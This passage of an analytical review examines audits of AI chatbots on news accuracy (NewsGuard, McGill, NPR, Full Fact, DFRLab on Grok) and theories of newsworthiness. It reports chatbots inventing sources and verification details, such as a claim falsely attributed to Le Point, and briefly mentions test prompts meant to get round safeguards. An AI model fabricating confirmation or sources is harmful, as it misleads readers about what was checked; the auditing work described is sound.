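- A malign prompt tries to make the chatbot produce the falsehood, perhaps as a news article about Grosu's insult, and sometimes includes instructions for getting round the safeguards.

That makes 30 answers per chatbot and roughly 300 per round. The analysts score each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim and merely urges caution counts as misinformation.

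The three kinds of prompt measure different things. Malign prompts show whether a propagandist could use the chatbot as a writing tool, which matters, but a chatbot that fails on them could still never mislead an honest reader. NewsGuard also audited voice assistants, and the results differed widely by kind of prompt. ChatGPT's voice mode repeated false claims in 13 of 60 answers and Google's Gemini Live in 14 of 60, but with malign prompts alone the rates were 50% and 45%. If each kind of prompt made up a third of the test, malign prompts account for 10 of ChatGPT's 13 failures and 9 of Gemini's 14, and the two systems repeated a falsehood about one time in ten on the other prompts.

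NewsGuard replies that many real users come with an agenda or a wrong assumption, and that bad actors already use chatbots at scale. That is a fair reason to run all three kinds of prompt, but a weaker reason to average them into a single public figure. The company also supplies data for AI guardrails, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need them.

The monitor is also limited because every claim in it is false. A chatbot that answered "that is untrue" to everything would get a perfect score but would be useless to a news reader. Verification means telling true claims from false ones, and the monitor tests only whether a chatbot rejects the false ones.

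### Whether fewer refusals brought more falsehoods

In August 2024, the chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time and declined to respond 31% of the time. A year later, they repeated false claims 35% of the time and never declined. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the rise to a trade-off in which chatbots gained live web search and stopped refusing to discuss the news, but then treated unreliable pages as credible.

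This explanation is plausible and fits the EBU's 2025 tests, in which refusals nearly disappeared, but NewsGuard's own earlier and later rounds make it look much less certain. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the first round's results, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives the results from a year later. The table's last column shows the share of falsehoods among the answers that took a position.

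| Round | False claim repeated | No response | Debunked | False, excluding non-responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

Refusals fell and falsehoods rose between the two Augusts, but both fell between the two Julys, refusals by 24 points and falsehoods by 10. Between July and August 2025 the falsehood rate rose by 15 points, nearly as much as in the whole year between the Augusts, while the refusal rate changed by only five.

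With a sample of only ten claims, a single claim that fooled every chatbot under every prompt would add 10 percentage points to the rate. The news is also harder for chatbots to get right in some months. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes that month's high rate to a run of breaking stories, including the outbreak of war between Israel and Iran.

Even the August figures support only part of the trade-off. If the chatbots had answered the questions they declined in 2024 and got them wrong as often as the rest, the falsehood rate would have been 26%, still below the 35% recorded a year later. The refused questions may have been harder than average, which would explain more of the rise. But The Decoder noted that Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024 and repeated nearly half of them a year later. Perplexity had refused no questions in 2024, so its decline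 must have another cause, either in its searches or in the choice of claims.

Users also got more good answers. NewsGuard (2025) combines falsehoods and refusals into a "fail rate", which fell from 49% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025. Of the 31 percentage points that had been refusals, roughly 17 became falsehoods and 14 became debunks. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, but the fail rate treats them as equal. Reuters' *DeepSeek’s chatbot achieves 17% accuracy, trails Western rivals in NewsGuard audit* reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, repeated false claims 30% of the time and gave vague or unhelpful answers 53% of the time, for a fail rate of 83%. That rate counts every non-answer as a failure, whereas a newspaper would not consider it an error to print nothing about half the rumours it heard.

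NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives the most recent public false-claim rate, more than 28% for 11 chatbots, but no refusal rate. NewsGuard ran another round in May but announced no headline figure, and Jordaan's *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (2026) still cited the 28% in August. The January rate is lower than the rate for August 2025, but the monthly figures vary too much for one quarter to establish a trend.

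A Canadian audit gives better evidence about abstention, because it put the same stories to every model and included many that no model could have known about. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, a study from McGill University, asked models about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search switched off. For stories that happened after a model's training data ended, the only honest answer is that it doesn't know. These are the results for three of the cheaper models:

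| Model | Showed some knowledge of stories before its cut-off | Answered in substance about stories after it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5-mini) | 89% | 72% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 7% |

ChatGPT invented an account of about half the stories it could not have known about, and 69% of the answers it gave about them were inaccurate. When asked about Calgary's water crisis of June 2024, which followed a burst water main, it described flash floods. It also wrote that the Bank of Canada had held interest rates steady in a month when the bank had cut them.

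Claude mostly avoided this, but it also withheld answers about stories it might have known. For every 100 stories it could not know, it withheld about 65 more answers than ChatGPT, and for every 100 it might have known, it withheld 57 more. Many of those 57 would have been only partly right, since the cheaper models' knowledgeable answers were fully accurate just 37% of the time. Bridgman and Owen used Claude as their main AI tool, including for parts of the scoring, so a small bias in its favour is possible, but hardly one large enough to explain the gap between 7% and 72%.

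More capable models can help, as can more cautious ones. OpenAI's more capable model gave substantive answers on about 24% of the unknowable stories, compared with 72% for its cheaper model. For Grok's models, the figures were about 41% and 68%. Better models seem to be better at recognising what they don't know, though they are still far from reliable at it. A company that gives its free users a cheaper model is also giving them more invented answers.

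### Why chatbots did well against foreign propaganda

The headline result of a test that Huo reported in August 2026 is much more favourable. On average, chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and put a neutral and a leading question about each to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and to four search engines. All six chatbots corrected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

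That leaves about a quarter of answers that failed or were muddled, which is close to the 28% in NewsGuard's January round. The two reports therefore differ mostly in their tone and in the comparisons they make. NPR's test should also have been easier, because it had no malign prompts and covered only the six most popular chatbots. In August 2025 the rates for individual chatbots had ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot, which NPR did not test.

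The age of the claims probably matters too. NewsGuard's monitor uses claims in the month they are spreading, whereas NPR collected its answers in mid-July, when some of the stories were seven months old and fact-checkers had had plenty of time to publish rebuttals. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told Huo that in his research, AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were abundant and reliable ones scarce. That is usually the case online in the first hours of a story.

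The new result is the comparison with search engines. For this comparison, NPR counted a chatbot as failing only if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a page of search results as failing only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search results, even though the rule favoured search engines by passing any page with one good link, even among nine bad ones. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most.

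Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. The second objection is partly right, since partial warnings do help careful readers. But they may do little for other readers, as one of Meta AI's answers shows. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had published no such thing. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A newsroom would have treated the lack of confirmation as a reason not to run the story.

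### Before and after a fact-check exists

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested more directly whether chatbots depend on other people's verification. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of that claim, and asked again afterwards. In August, Full Fact reported 39 major errors from the first five months.

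Of these, 33 came before publication, and 27 of the 33 concerned a picture or a video. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. Grok also accepted a claim that a clip of a fire near Glasgow Central Station showed an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT went further and said the clip matched an Israeli outlet's footage of a building, giving a street name and the date in 2024 when the outlet had posted it. Invented details like these are worse than a simple mistake because they make it look as if the clip has been checked.

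AI systems also mistook real material for fake. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, said that real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. NewsGuard's monitor would never detect this kind of mistake.

After Full Fact published its articles, the models often corrected their answers, sometimes citing those articles. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture now rejected it. But two Gemini models still called a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission real, and Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but wrongly added that he was not the mayor of New York.

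Full Fact found 39 errors but doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated. Google and OpenAI also pointed out that Full Fact had used developer access instead of the ordinary apps, and OpenAI said that links to social media posts are harder to assess than image files. Two of the three Gemini models were from an older generation. Google added that when it retested the claims on its own website, Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so the retest can't show how Gemini would have answered on the first day.

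### Whether readers can see where a claim comes from

An assistant that can't verify a claim can at least show its source and let the reader judge. In March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The task was deliberately easy, since pasting any excerpt into Google returned the original article in the first three results. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools generally guessed when they should have declined to answer, and that paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ChatGPT answered all 200 queries and got 57% completely wrong and 28% completely right.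 Perplexity, the best of the eight, was wrong 37% of the time.

Those products are no longer current, but later evidence shows that attribution is still patchy. In the McGill audit, 92% of the answers that drew on training knowledge of a story named no source. When Bridgman and Owen turned on web search and asked questions about 140 recent articles, the answers linked to a Canadian news site 52% of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time.

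When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the models named it in 74% to 97% of answers. Part of that improvement comes from repeating a name already in the question. Still, the result suggests, as Bridgman and Owen argue, that leaving sources out of the text is a design choice rather than a technical limit.

A linked source also may not support the claim. Huo cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

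To weigh a claim, a reader also needs to know how the source knows it. "Three people who were on the call" is much better evidence than "people familiar with the matter", and journalists include such phrases to help readers judge the claim. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (Vincent, Wang et al., 2025) tested whether models recognise them. Students and a journalism ethicist marked 557 sourced statements in 34 news stories, and six models then tried to find the same statements, the people or documents behind them, and the journalist's reason for using each source.

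Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the six models, found 76.6% of the statements. The models usually named the type of source correctly, but none recovered more than about 37% of the reasons for quoting a source. In a story about crowds at San Francisco's airport, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded that a woman lived locally and was starting her fifth year at university. It left out the reason the reporter had quoted her, which was that the airline had just removed her from an overbooked flight.

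These models are two or more generations old, and newer ones would probably do better. The scoring was also strict about where a reason ended and a job title began. When Vincent and colleagues merged the two, the best score rose to 51%. Even so, a system that misses how sources know things will struggle to tell whether two sources both witnessed an event or one is repeating the other.

### Breaking news and the names an editor would hold back

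All these weaknesses appear together in the first hours of a large event, when there are many pictures, few reporters and no fact-checks. During the first days of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users of the social network X could ask its built-in chatbot, Grok, about any post. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the conflict, nearly half of which dealt with misinformation or verification.

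One AI-generated video of a wrecked airport got more than 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times, and it answered 312 times. Grok said the video showed real damage at Tel Aviv's airport in 31% of the answers it gave before other users attached a correction to the post. In other answers, it called the video fake or placed it in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, sometimes giving conflicting answers within the same minute. Grok also reported seeing the words "Beirut Airport" in a video whose only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

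More than 60% of those early answers did not endorse the video, so Grok would get a fair mark on an accuracy test. But its verdict kept changing even though the evidence stayed the same, so many of the users who got the right answer were merely lucky. Grok's answers improved because people had checked the video. Once their correction appeared, Grok began citing it within about a minute and used it 67 times to call the video inauthentic.

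Grok made a subtler error with a second fake video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. It called the video real in several replies, citing accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN as support. Those reports established that Iran had struck the city, but had no bearing on whether the video showed the strike. An editor verifying the footage would match the buildings to a map and look for the person who filmed it.

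Grok could withhold judgement, however. A joke claiming that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent, safe in Israel, got over four million views. DFRLab found that, in more than 170 replies, Grok consistently said it could not verify this. A strange claim about a named person, with no supporting reports, may be easier to leave unconfirmed than a vivid video that fits the day's real news.

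Six months later, on 14 December 2025, gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Footage showed a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestling a gun from one of them. In answers to some users, Grok misidentified the footage as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. In answers to others, it misnamed the bystander as Edward Crabtree, a name that seems to have come from a website posing as a news outlet. Meanwhile, people on social media circulated photographs of an innocent Sydney man who had the same name as one of the suspects.

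A careful editor would have run the footage once someone had confirmed the place and time, and called the man "a bystander" until he, his family or the police had identified him. The suspect's name needs more caution, because even the correct name can lead readers to someone else who shares it. Newsrooms therefore usually wait for the police or a court to name the suspect, and then add an age and a suburb. They also hold back the names of the dead until officials have told the families, even when the editor has full grounds to believe the names are right.

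After the murders in Southport in 2024, the website Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect. *False information spread following Southport stabbings made by AI for profit* (Regent, 2026) reports the Alan Turing Institute's finding that the site existed to make money. An AI system that searched for the suspect's name that evening could have found it on what looked like a news site and in many posts that copied it. A reporter who asked where the name had come from would have found that no police officer, relative or court document had supplied it. How long to wait depends on how much a delay would harm the public, and waiting a few hours for a suspect's name usually does little harm. In the meantime, an editor can publish that the police have arrested someone but have not released a name, and an AI assistant can give the same answer without doing any further reporting.

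## What makes something newsworthy

Once the fire officer has confirmed the chlorine leak, the editor has a verified story. She also has true stories about the council budget, a road closure and the result of a school chess tournament, but they aren't all equally newsworthy. She may publish the chess result because it's true, but that doesn't give anyone outside the school a reason to read it.

Newsworthiness also differs from importance. A dam is no more important on the day of its inauguration than it was the day before. But *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965), the best-known study of how events become news, points out that the inauguration gets noticed while the building of the dam does not.

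The stories people share most differ from those newspapers make prominent. In *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) compared 711 prominent stories in ten British newspapers with the 25 stories from British news outlets that people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2014. The most popular item on Facebook was a set of pictures of a frozen lighthouse, with 586,250 shares, likes and comments. Powerful people and institutions featured in 30% of the newspaper stories but in none of Facebook's top ten. Sharing doesn't always signal approval, since some people share a story to disagree with it.

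### The editor who kept his rejects

For a week in February 1949, the wire editor of a morning newspaper in the American Midwest saved every news agency report he decided not to print. At one o'clock each morning, after finishing his pages, he went through the rejected reports and wrote on each one why he had left it out, if he could remember. White (1964) calls him Mr Gates in *The "Gatekeeper"*, a study first published in 1950. White took the term "gatekeeper" from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. It means anyone who decides which items pass to the next stage on their way to the public.

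Mr Gates had room for about a tenth of what three agencies sent him. In 423 of his notes he judged a story unworthy, for example because it was dull, trivial or "propaganda", or because of its subject ("He's too Red"). Another 910 notes gave reasons such as lack of space, bad timing, distance or a better version from a rival agency. White concluded that the selection of news is "highly subjective", but nearly half of all the notes were about space, and notes of this kind became more common as the night went on. A report that could have made the front page at 7.30 might have had no chance at 11. Much of what looks like an editor's taste may therefore be the result of stories competing for space.

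His account of his own taste was also unreliable. He told White that he went for human interest stories "in a big way", yet he printed only 7% of the human interest copy he received, by length, compared with 31% of the science copy. Duplication may explain part of the gap, because all three agencies covered the trial of Cardinal Mindszenty in Hungary and he needed only one version of each development.

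### Lists of news values

White had studied one man's reasons, while Galtung and Ruge, two Norwegian peace researchers, looked for criteria that any journalist might apply. Later writers called these criteria news values. Galtung and Ruge compared the world to a crowded radio dial and asked which signals a listener would notice. Their twelve factors appear below beside the closest equivalents in Harcup and O'Neill's list from half a century later.

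| 1965 factor | An event is more likely to become news if it... | Closest value in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | unfolds between one edition and the next | – |
| Threshold | is large or intensifying | Magnitude |
| Unambiguity | has one clear meaning | – |
| Meaningfulness | is culturally close or relevant to the audience | Relevance |
| Consonance | fits what people predict or want | – |
| Unexpectedness | is unpredictable or rare | Surprise |
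| Continuity | concerns something already in the news | Follow-up |
| Composition | balances the other stories in the edition | – |
| Elite nations | involves powerful countries | Relevance |
| Elite people | involves powerful or famous people | Power elite; celebrity |
| Persons | looks like the work of particular individuals | – |
| Negativity | has bad consequences | Bad news; conflict |

The newer list also includes exclusivity, audio-visuals, shareability, entertainment, drama, good news and the news organisation's own agenda.

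Galtung and Ruge proposed that the more factors an event has, the more likely it is to become news, and that an event weak on one factor must make up for it on another. News from a distant country, for example, should need to involve a more prominent person to get into the newspaper. They tested this on four Norwegian newspapers' coverage of three foreign crises. Stories about the Congo in 1960 fit the prediction, with top Congolese leaders appearing in 47% of items and top Belgian leaders in 15%, while ordinary Belgians appeared slightly more often than ordinary Congolese. Contrary to the prediction, ordinary Cubans appeared four times as often as ordinary Americans in stories about the Cuban crisis.

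The theory is hard to refute because it is so flexible. If an event needs any six of the twelve factors, it can qualify in 924 different ways, and both predictability and unpredictability count towards newsworthiness. *International News*, a critique in the journal that had published the original paper, argued that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove. It also said that most tests neglected data from outside the media. Without an independent record of what happened in the Congo, nobody can tell which events the newspapers left out.

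In *What Is News?* (2001), Harcup and O'Neill looked for the twelve factors in 1,276 leading stories from three British newspapers and struggled to apply them. They couldn't say whether 20 deaths in ten road accidents were "bigger" than five in one rail crash. The category of elite people included both the Spice Girls and the president of the United States. Unambiguity was the most common factor, but reporters learn to write clear opening sentences, so the clarity may have come from the reporter rather than the event. Size ranked only tenth. Harcup and O'Neill, both former journalists, often asked why a story was in the paper at all.

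They replaced the twelve factors with ten values of their own, and expanded these to fifteen after the later study. They found bad news in 62% of that study's 711 stories, surprise in 49% and entertainment in 47%.

### Whether the lists describe, justify or rationalise

These percentages describe what newspapers print, which is not enough to show how editors choose. If 62% of the stories that editors rejected were also bad news, being bad news made no difference to the choice. Harcup and O'Neill acknowledge that they had no rejected stories to compare, and White had them from only one editor.

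A deeper objection is that events may not have news values until a journalist writes about them. Bednarek and Caple (2017), in *Delving into the Discourse*, criticise Galtung and Ruge for treating newsworthiness as something events either have or lack. In 1999, for instance, the Daily Mail presented Britain's new minimum wage as bad news for employers and workers alike. Another newspaper could have called it good news for either, so a researcher who coded the Mail's story as "negative" would have been measuring the paper's politics.

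Editors may also make up their reasons for a decision afterwards. During the Mindszenty trial, an American cardinal complained that the news agencies were not giving the sources for their daily reports. The complaint reached Mr Gates three times, once from each agency. He rejected it first as propaganda, then for lack of space and as "pure propaganda", and finally with only "Would pass". He later told White that he was prejudiced against a "publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome", and this prejudice may explain all three decisions better than his notes do.

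Other choices may have little to do with the editor. Whitney (1982) cites a study of 24 Iowa newspapers that got all their state, national and international news from one Associated Press wire. The researchers ranked 13 kinds of story by how much the agency sent and how much the newspapers used, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.915, where 1 is perfect agreement. An editor at one of these papers could sincerely have said that he chose his mix of crime and politics to meet his readers' needs, when he was mostly reproducing the agency's mix. But the agency may have learned what editors wanted, and the correlation doesn't show how editors chose between two crime stories. Newsrooms also shape their staff. *The Roots of a Sociology of News* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001) discusses White's study alongside one by Warren Breed. Breed examined how news organisations teach reporters to follow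 policy, and did not focus on any one editor's preferences.

Lists of news values are weakest as justifications for running a story. Galtung and Ruge urged journalists to "counteract all twelve factors" in theirs, for example by reporting more long-term developments and more ordinary people in distant countries. The cultural theorist Stuart Hall went further, arguing that news values look like neutral routines but favour the outlook of powerful elites. An editor who defends a story by saying that it has celebrity and conflict has described what editors usually choose, but has not explained why they should choose it. An AI system trained to imitate past front pages could agree closely with editors by learning these habits, but that agreement would not justify its choices either.

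### A formula for newsworthiness

The economists Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *What is Newsworthy?*, start from a reason. In their model, a well-meaning news outlet knows what has happened, and its audience has to make a decision that depends on it. If the outlet reports the event, people make the best decision for the actual situation. If it doesn't, they act on what they already expected. The difference between the two results is their regret, and the outlet should report when

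regret ≥ cost of attention

Whether a story deserves the audience's attention depends partly on the value of whatever else they could have been reading. Since that value varies from day to day, an event with higher regret is more likely to make the news.

To measure regret, the economists use a proper scoring rule, a tool for grading forecasts. It gives a forecaster a penalty that grows as the outcome departs from the forecast, and it is "proper" if she can expect the lowest penalty by stating what she really believes. Here the audience's expectation takes the place of the forecast, so a large penalty means a lot of news. Armona and colleagues prove that, whatever decision the audience faces, the best probability of reporting rises with some proper scoring rule. The right rule depends on the decision, but as a default they propose the continuous ranked probability score:

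S(F, ω) = ∫ (F(x) − 1[ω ≤ x])² dx

- ω is what happened, expressed as a number.
- x runs through all the values that were possible.
- F(x) is the probability that the audience gave beforehand to a result of x or less.
- 1[ω ≤ x] equals 1 if the actual result was x or less, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a town has two schools, and on an ordinary morning parents think there is a 90% chance that neither is closed, an 8% chance that one is, and a 2% chance that both are. Then F is 0.90 between zero and one, and 0.98 between one and two. If both schools close, the indicator is 0 over both intervals, and the score is 0.90² + 0.98² = 1.77. If neither closes, the indicator is 1 over both, and the score is (0.90 − 1)² + (0.98 − 1)² = 0.01.

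Now suppose that forecasters predicted heavy snow the night before, and parents put the chances at 10%, 20% and 70%.

| Schools closed | Score on an ordinary day | Score after the snow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 1.30 |
| One | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Both | 1.77 | 0.10 |

After the forecast, the surprising news is that both schools are open. If the threshold for readers' attention is 1 on this scale, because the council is voting on its budget, the editor should report two closures on an ordinary day but leave out a single one. On a quieter day, when the threshold falls to 0.5, the editor should report the single closure too.

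### How well it fits television news

Armona and colleagues tested the score on the evening news of the three big American networks, using an archive of broadcasts from 1968 to 2013. They estimated viewers' expectations from earlier data, such as past unemployment rates, without using the networks' own reports. For every subject they studied, the networks were more likely to run a story on days with a higher score. Their *Supplemental Appendix for What is Newsworthy?* also compares the score with a much more flexible statistical model, which could combine the outcome and the expectation in any way that fitted the broadcasts. In the table, 100% means the score did as well as the flexible model, and 0% means it did no better than predicting the same amount of coverage every day.

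| Subject | Fit relative to the flexible model |
|---|---|
| Daily change in the stock market | 100% |
| US military deaths in Afghanistan | 87% |
| US military deaths in Iraq | 66% |
| Unemployment rate | 41% |
| Rain and snow | 19% |

The stock market result is impressive because the score also predicts a pattern that is hard to guess. When the market is volatile, small movements get more coverage than usual and large ones get less. Even at 100%, the score failed to predict some broadcasts, since the flexible model missed a good deal too. The low figure for rain may partly reflect the method, which counted any weather story, including those about heatwaves and tornadoes.

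The score also casts doubt on some evidence of bias towards bad news. The networks were 5.4 percentage points more likely to report the unemployment rate when it had risen. But large rises are more common than large falls, so rises tend to be more surprising. After the economists controlled for the score, the gap shrank to 2.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Galtung and Ruge had already listed unexpectedness in 1965 as one reason news outlets favour bad news.

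A good fit doesn't show that the networks were trying to serve their viewers' interests, because a broadcaster that only wanted to startle people into watching would also report surprises.

### Four hard cases

An event that everyone expects can still be newsworthy if its consequences are great. Suppose a town's only emergency department closes on a date that the hospital announced a year ago. If everyone knows the date, the closure scores zero under this and every other scoring rule that the theorem allows, however many lives it affects. Yet any local editor would report it. The model can partly explain this if we extend it beyond a single person with a single expectation, because real audiences include newcomers and people who have forgotten the date. Planned events are also cheaper to cover, and the linguist Allan Bell, whom Harcup and O'Neill cite, argued that journalists are more likely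 to cover events they can schedule. But the model leaves out another effect of publication. When residents see the closure on the front page, each of them learns that the others know too, which helps them to organise a protest.

In March 1999, The Sun reported that a puppy called Annie had fallen 120 feet off a cliff and trotted away. When a yes-or-no event happens that people gave probability p, it scores (1 − p)². A chlorine leak with a probability of 1% therefore scores 0.98, and a puppy's escape with a probability of one in a million scores almost exactly 1, so the default rule ranks the puppy above the leak. The full model avoids this mistake because nobody would act differently after reading about Annie, so the regret is zero. But zero regret would also keep her story out of the newspaper altogether, along with much of the entertainment that Harcup and O'Neill counted. Readers enjoy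 such stories, and an editor can reasonably print one, though probably not in place of the leak.

**A slow harm may never seem new.** If a town's air pollution rises by 1% a month, no monthly figure will surprise anyone who saw the last one, but after ten years pollution will have more than tripled. The unfinished dam poses the same problem. The formula can handle such cases if the editor measures surprise against what residents believe instead of last month's figure. If they still think the air is as clean as it was ten years ago, the true level of pollution will score highly every day until somebody tells them. Armona and colleagues note that their reasoning still works when the outlet knows that its audience's expectations are wrong. A journalist can also present a slow change in a way that people notice. For example, one of the most shared stories on Twitter in 2014 was a Telegraph graphic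 showing the number of Palestinian children killed by Israeli forces over a period of time.

Some stories matter only to a minority. Suppose a fault at the water works makes tap water dangerous for 80 people who have dialysis at home but leaves it safe for everyone else. A notification to 40,000 phones takes each reader perhaps ten seconds, or 111 hours in total. By a simple comparison of time taken and time saved, the notification is worthwhile if it saves each of the 80 people more than 83 minutes. A warning that could save a life easily passes that test. News that the council is cutting a bus route used by the same 80 people might not, and if editors decide every case this way, small groups will lose nearly every time. Notifying only those affected would take up far less of readers' time, but then the other residents wouldn't learn that the route was going, and the 80 may need their votes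 to save it.

The choice of what to measure can determine whose interests count. Armona and colleagues found that the networks were 10 percentage points likelier to report American military deaths in Iraq than in Afghanistan, but the gap disappeared once they controlled for the score. Their measure left out Iraqi and Afghan deaths, so it could not detect a bias against reporting them. TRANSCEND's *Foreign Correspondence 50 Years Later* (2020), a look back at the Norwegian study, argues that ordinary people in poor countries still make the news mainly through disasters, coups and wars.

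### What a system would have to know

To make these judgements, an AI system would first need to know who its audience is and what decisions they face, since the dialysis warning is vital to some readers and useless to others. Human editors don't always know this either. The journalism researcher Walter Gieber studied 16 wire editors in Wisconsin in the 1950s and found that they had no "real perception of their audience", according to White. An assistant that answers one person at a time could in principle do better, by asking whether that person is on dialysis.

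An AI system would also need information about what that audience already believes. A language model's training data and search results can show what publishers have written about the town's air, but not how many residents have read it. The model also can't judge what is new to residents by what is missing from its training data. An event after the training cut-off may already be widely known, and residents may be unaware of a danger in the air that thousands of scientific papers in the training data describe.

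Whether a story is chosen also depends on the stories it competes with, which a system that rates one story at a time can't take into account. In *Testing the Effects of Relative Newsworthiness on News Selection*, Kim and Lu (2026) showed 982 Americans sets of four headlines, drawn at random from a pool, and asked which story they would most like to read. People were more likely to choose a headline when other participants had rated it as more newsworthy than the others in the set. The effect was weaker when the headline came from a source that leaned towards the opposing party. Participants were choosing for themselves, so the experiment doesn't show what an editor should choose for readers, but Mr Gates's notes about space suggest that editors' choices also depend on the alternatives.

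Finally, somebody has to tell the system what publication is for. If the aim is to help people make decisions, the bus route should take priority over Annie the puppy. The puppy should probably come first if the aim is to maximize shares, and audience data can't settle which aim is right. A newspaper's editor and owner choose the aim and answer for it. The company that trains an AI assistant makes this choice for the assistant, sometimes without regarding it as an editorial decision.

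## How AI systems choose and rank news

An editor who uses an AI system to sort incoming stories has to trust it to pick the ones a good journalist would. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system could do this on a beat they knew well, the use of generative AI in newsrooms.

### Finding leads and scoring them

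Three of the researchers read 20 trade articles and listed 75 leads, meaning specific uses of AI that a reporter might follow up. Each then scored every lead's newsworthiness from 1 to 5. Five OpenAI models received the same articles and a prompt with four criteria: relevance to current issues, the number of people affected, potential for controversy, and, with double weight, whether a general audience could understand the story.

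Finding the leads and scoring them are separate tasks, and the models were much better at finding them. The usual measure for the first task is F1, which combines precision (the share of the system's finds that are real leads) with recall (the share of real leads that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a system can't score well by listing everything or by listing only one safe item. The best model, o3, found 72 of the 75 leads and added 7 that the researchers had not listed, which gave it a precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.94.

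| Model | Leads found, of 75 | Extra leads | F1 | Same score as the human average | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72 | 7 | 0.94 | 44% | 86% |
| o4-mini | 65 | 2 | 0.92 | 46% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 11 | 0.86 | 16% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 7 | 0.77 | 14% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 24 | 0.75 | 37% | 80% |

GPT-5, the newest of the five, listed the most spurious leads. The researchers had refined their prompt on the same collection they drew the 20 test articles from, so all these results may slightly overstate the models' performance.

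Coming within one point of the human average 92% of the time is easy on a five-point scale when most of the averages are close together. The error statistics in the paper imply that the human averages had a standard deviation of about 0.67 points. A program that gave every lead the overall human average, regardless of the article, would therefore have had a typical error of 0.67, lower than the 0.90 for o4-mini, the most accurate model. If the averages followed a bell curve, this program would have come within one point about 86% of the time.

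Giving every lead the same score would have been useless for ranking them. The models' scores gave some indication of which leads were better, with correlations with the human averages ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4o to 0.52 for o3, where 1 is a perfect correlation. All the models scored too generously on average, but this matters little to an editor who only wants the leads in order.

### A week of live use

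Hagar and colleagues then ran o3 for a week on articles from Google Alerts. It extracted 274 leads from 89 articles, and each daily run cost about 15 cents. One of the researchers, a working reporter on the beat, checked a random sample of 20.

The reporter and the model gave the same score to 4 of the 15 leads (26.7%) and came within one point on 7 (46.7%). With so few leads, these percentages are very imprecise. They are also no better than chance, since two people picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would match 20% of the time and come within one point 52% of the time. Agreement was probably lower than in the first test partly because the model was compared with one person, whereas averaging three people's scores removes many of the extreme ones.

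When the model and the reporter disagreed, the model tended to overrate vague descriptions of new technology, such as "AI-driven investigative tools", which might become a story after a lot more reporting. It also tended to underrate plain accounts of tools that had changed how a newsroom worked. To pursue a lead, the reporter wanted to know who was using the tool, since when, what it cost, and whom to call.

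The prompt may explain some of this, since it covered the potential to affect many people, which even a vague claim can have, but not whether a lead contained enough detail to act on. It also covered impact, though, so the instructions are a poor explanation for the model's low scores on leads with real effects.

Still, the model and the reporter both gave high scores to three leads in the sample that were new to the reporter. If the sample was typical, the week's full list contained about 40 such leads, though the sample is so small that the true number could be far lower or higher. The list may be worth 15 cents a day to a reporter who can skim it and ignore most of it. But the model gave low scores to half of the leads that the reporter rated highly, so reading only the top of the list would be risky.

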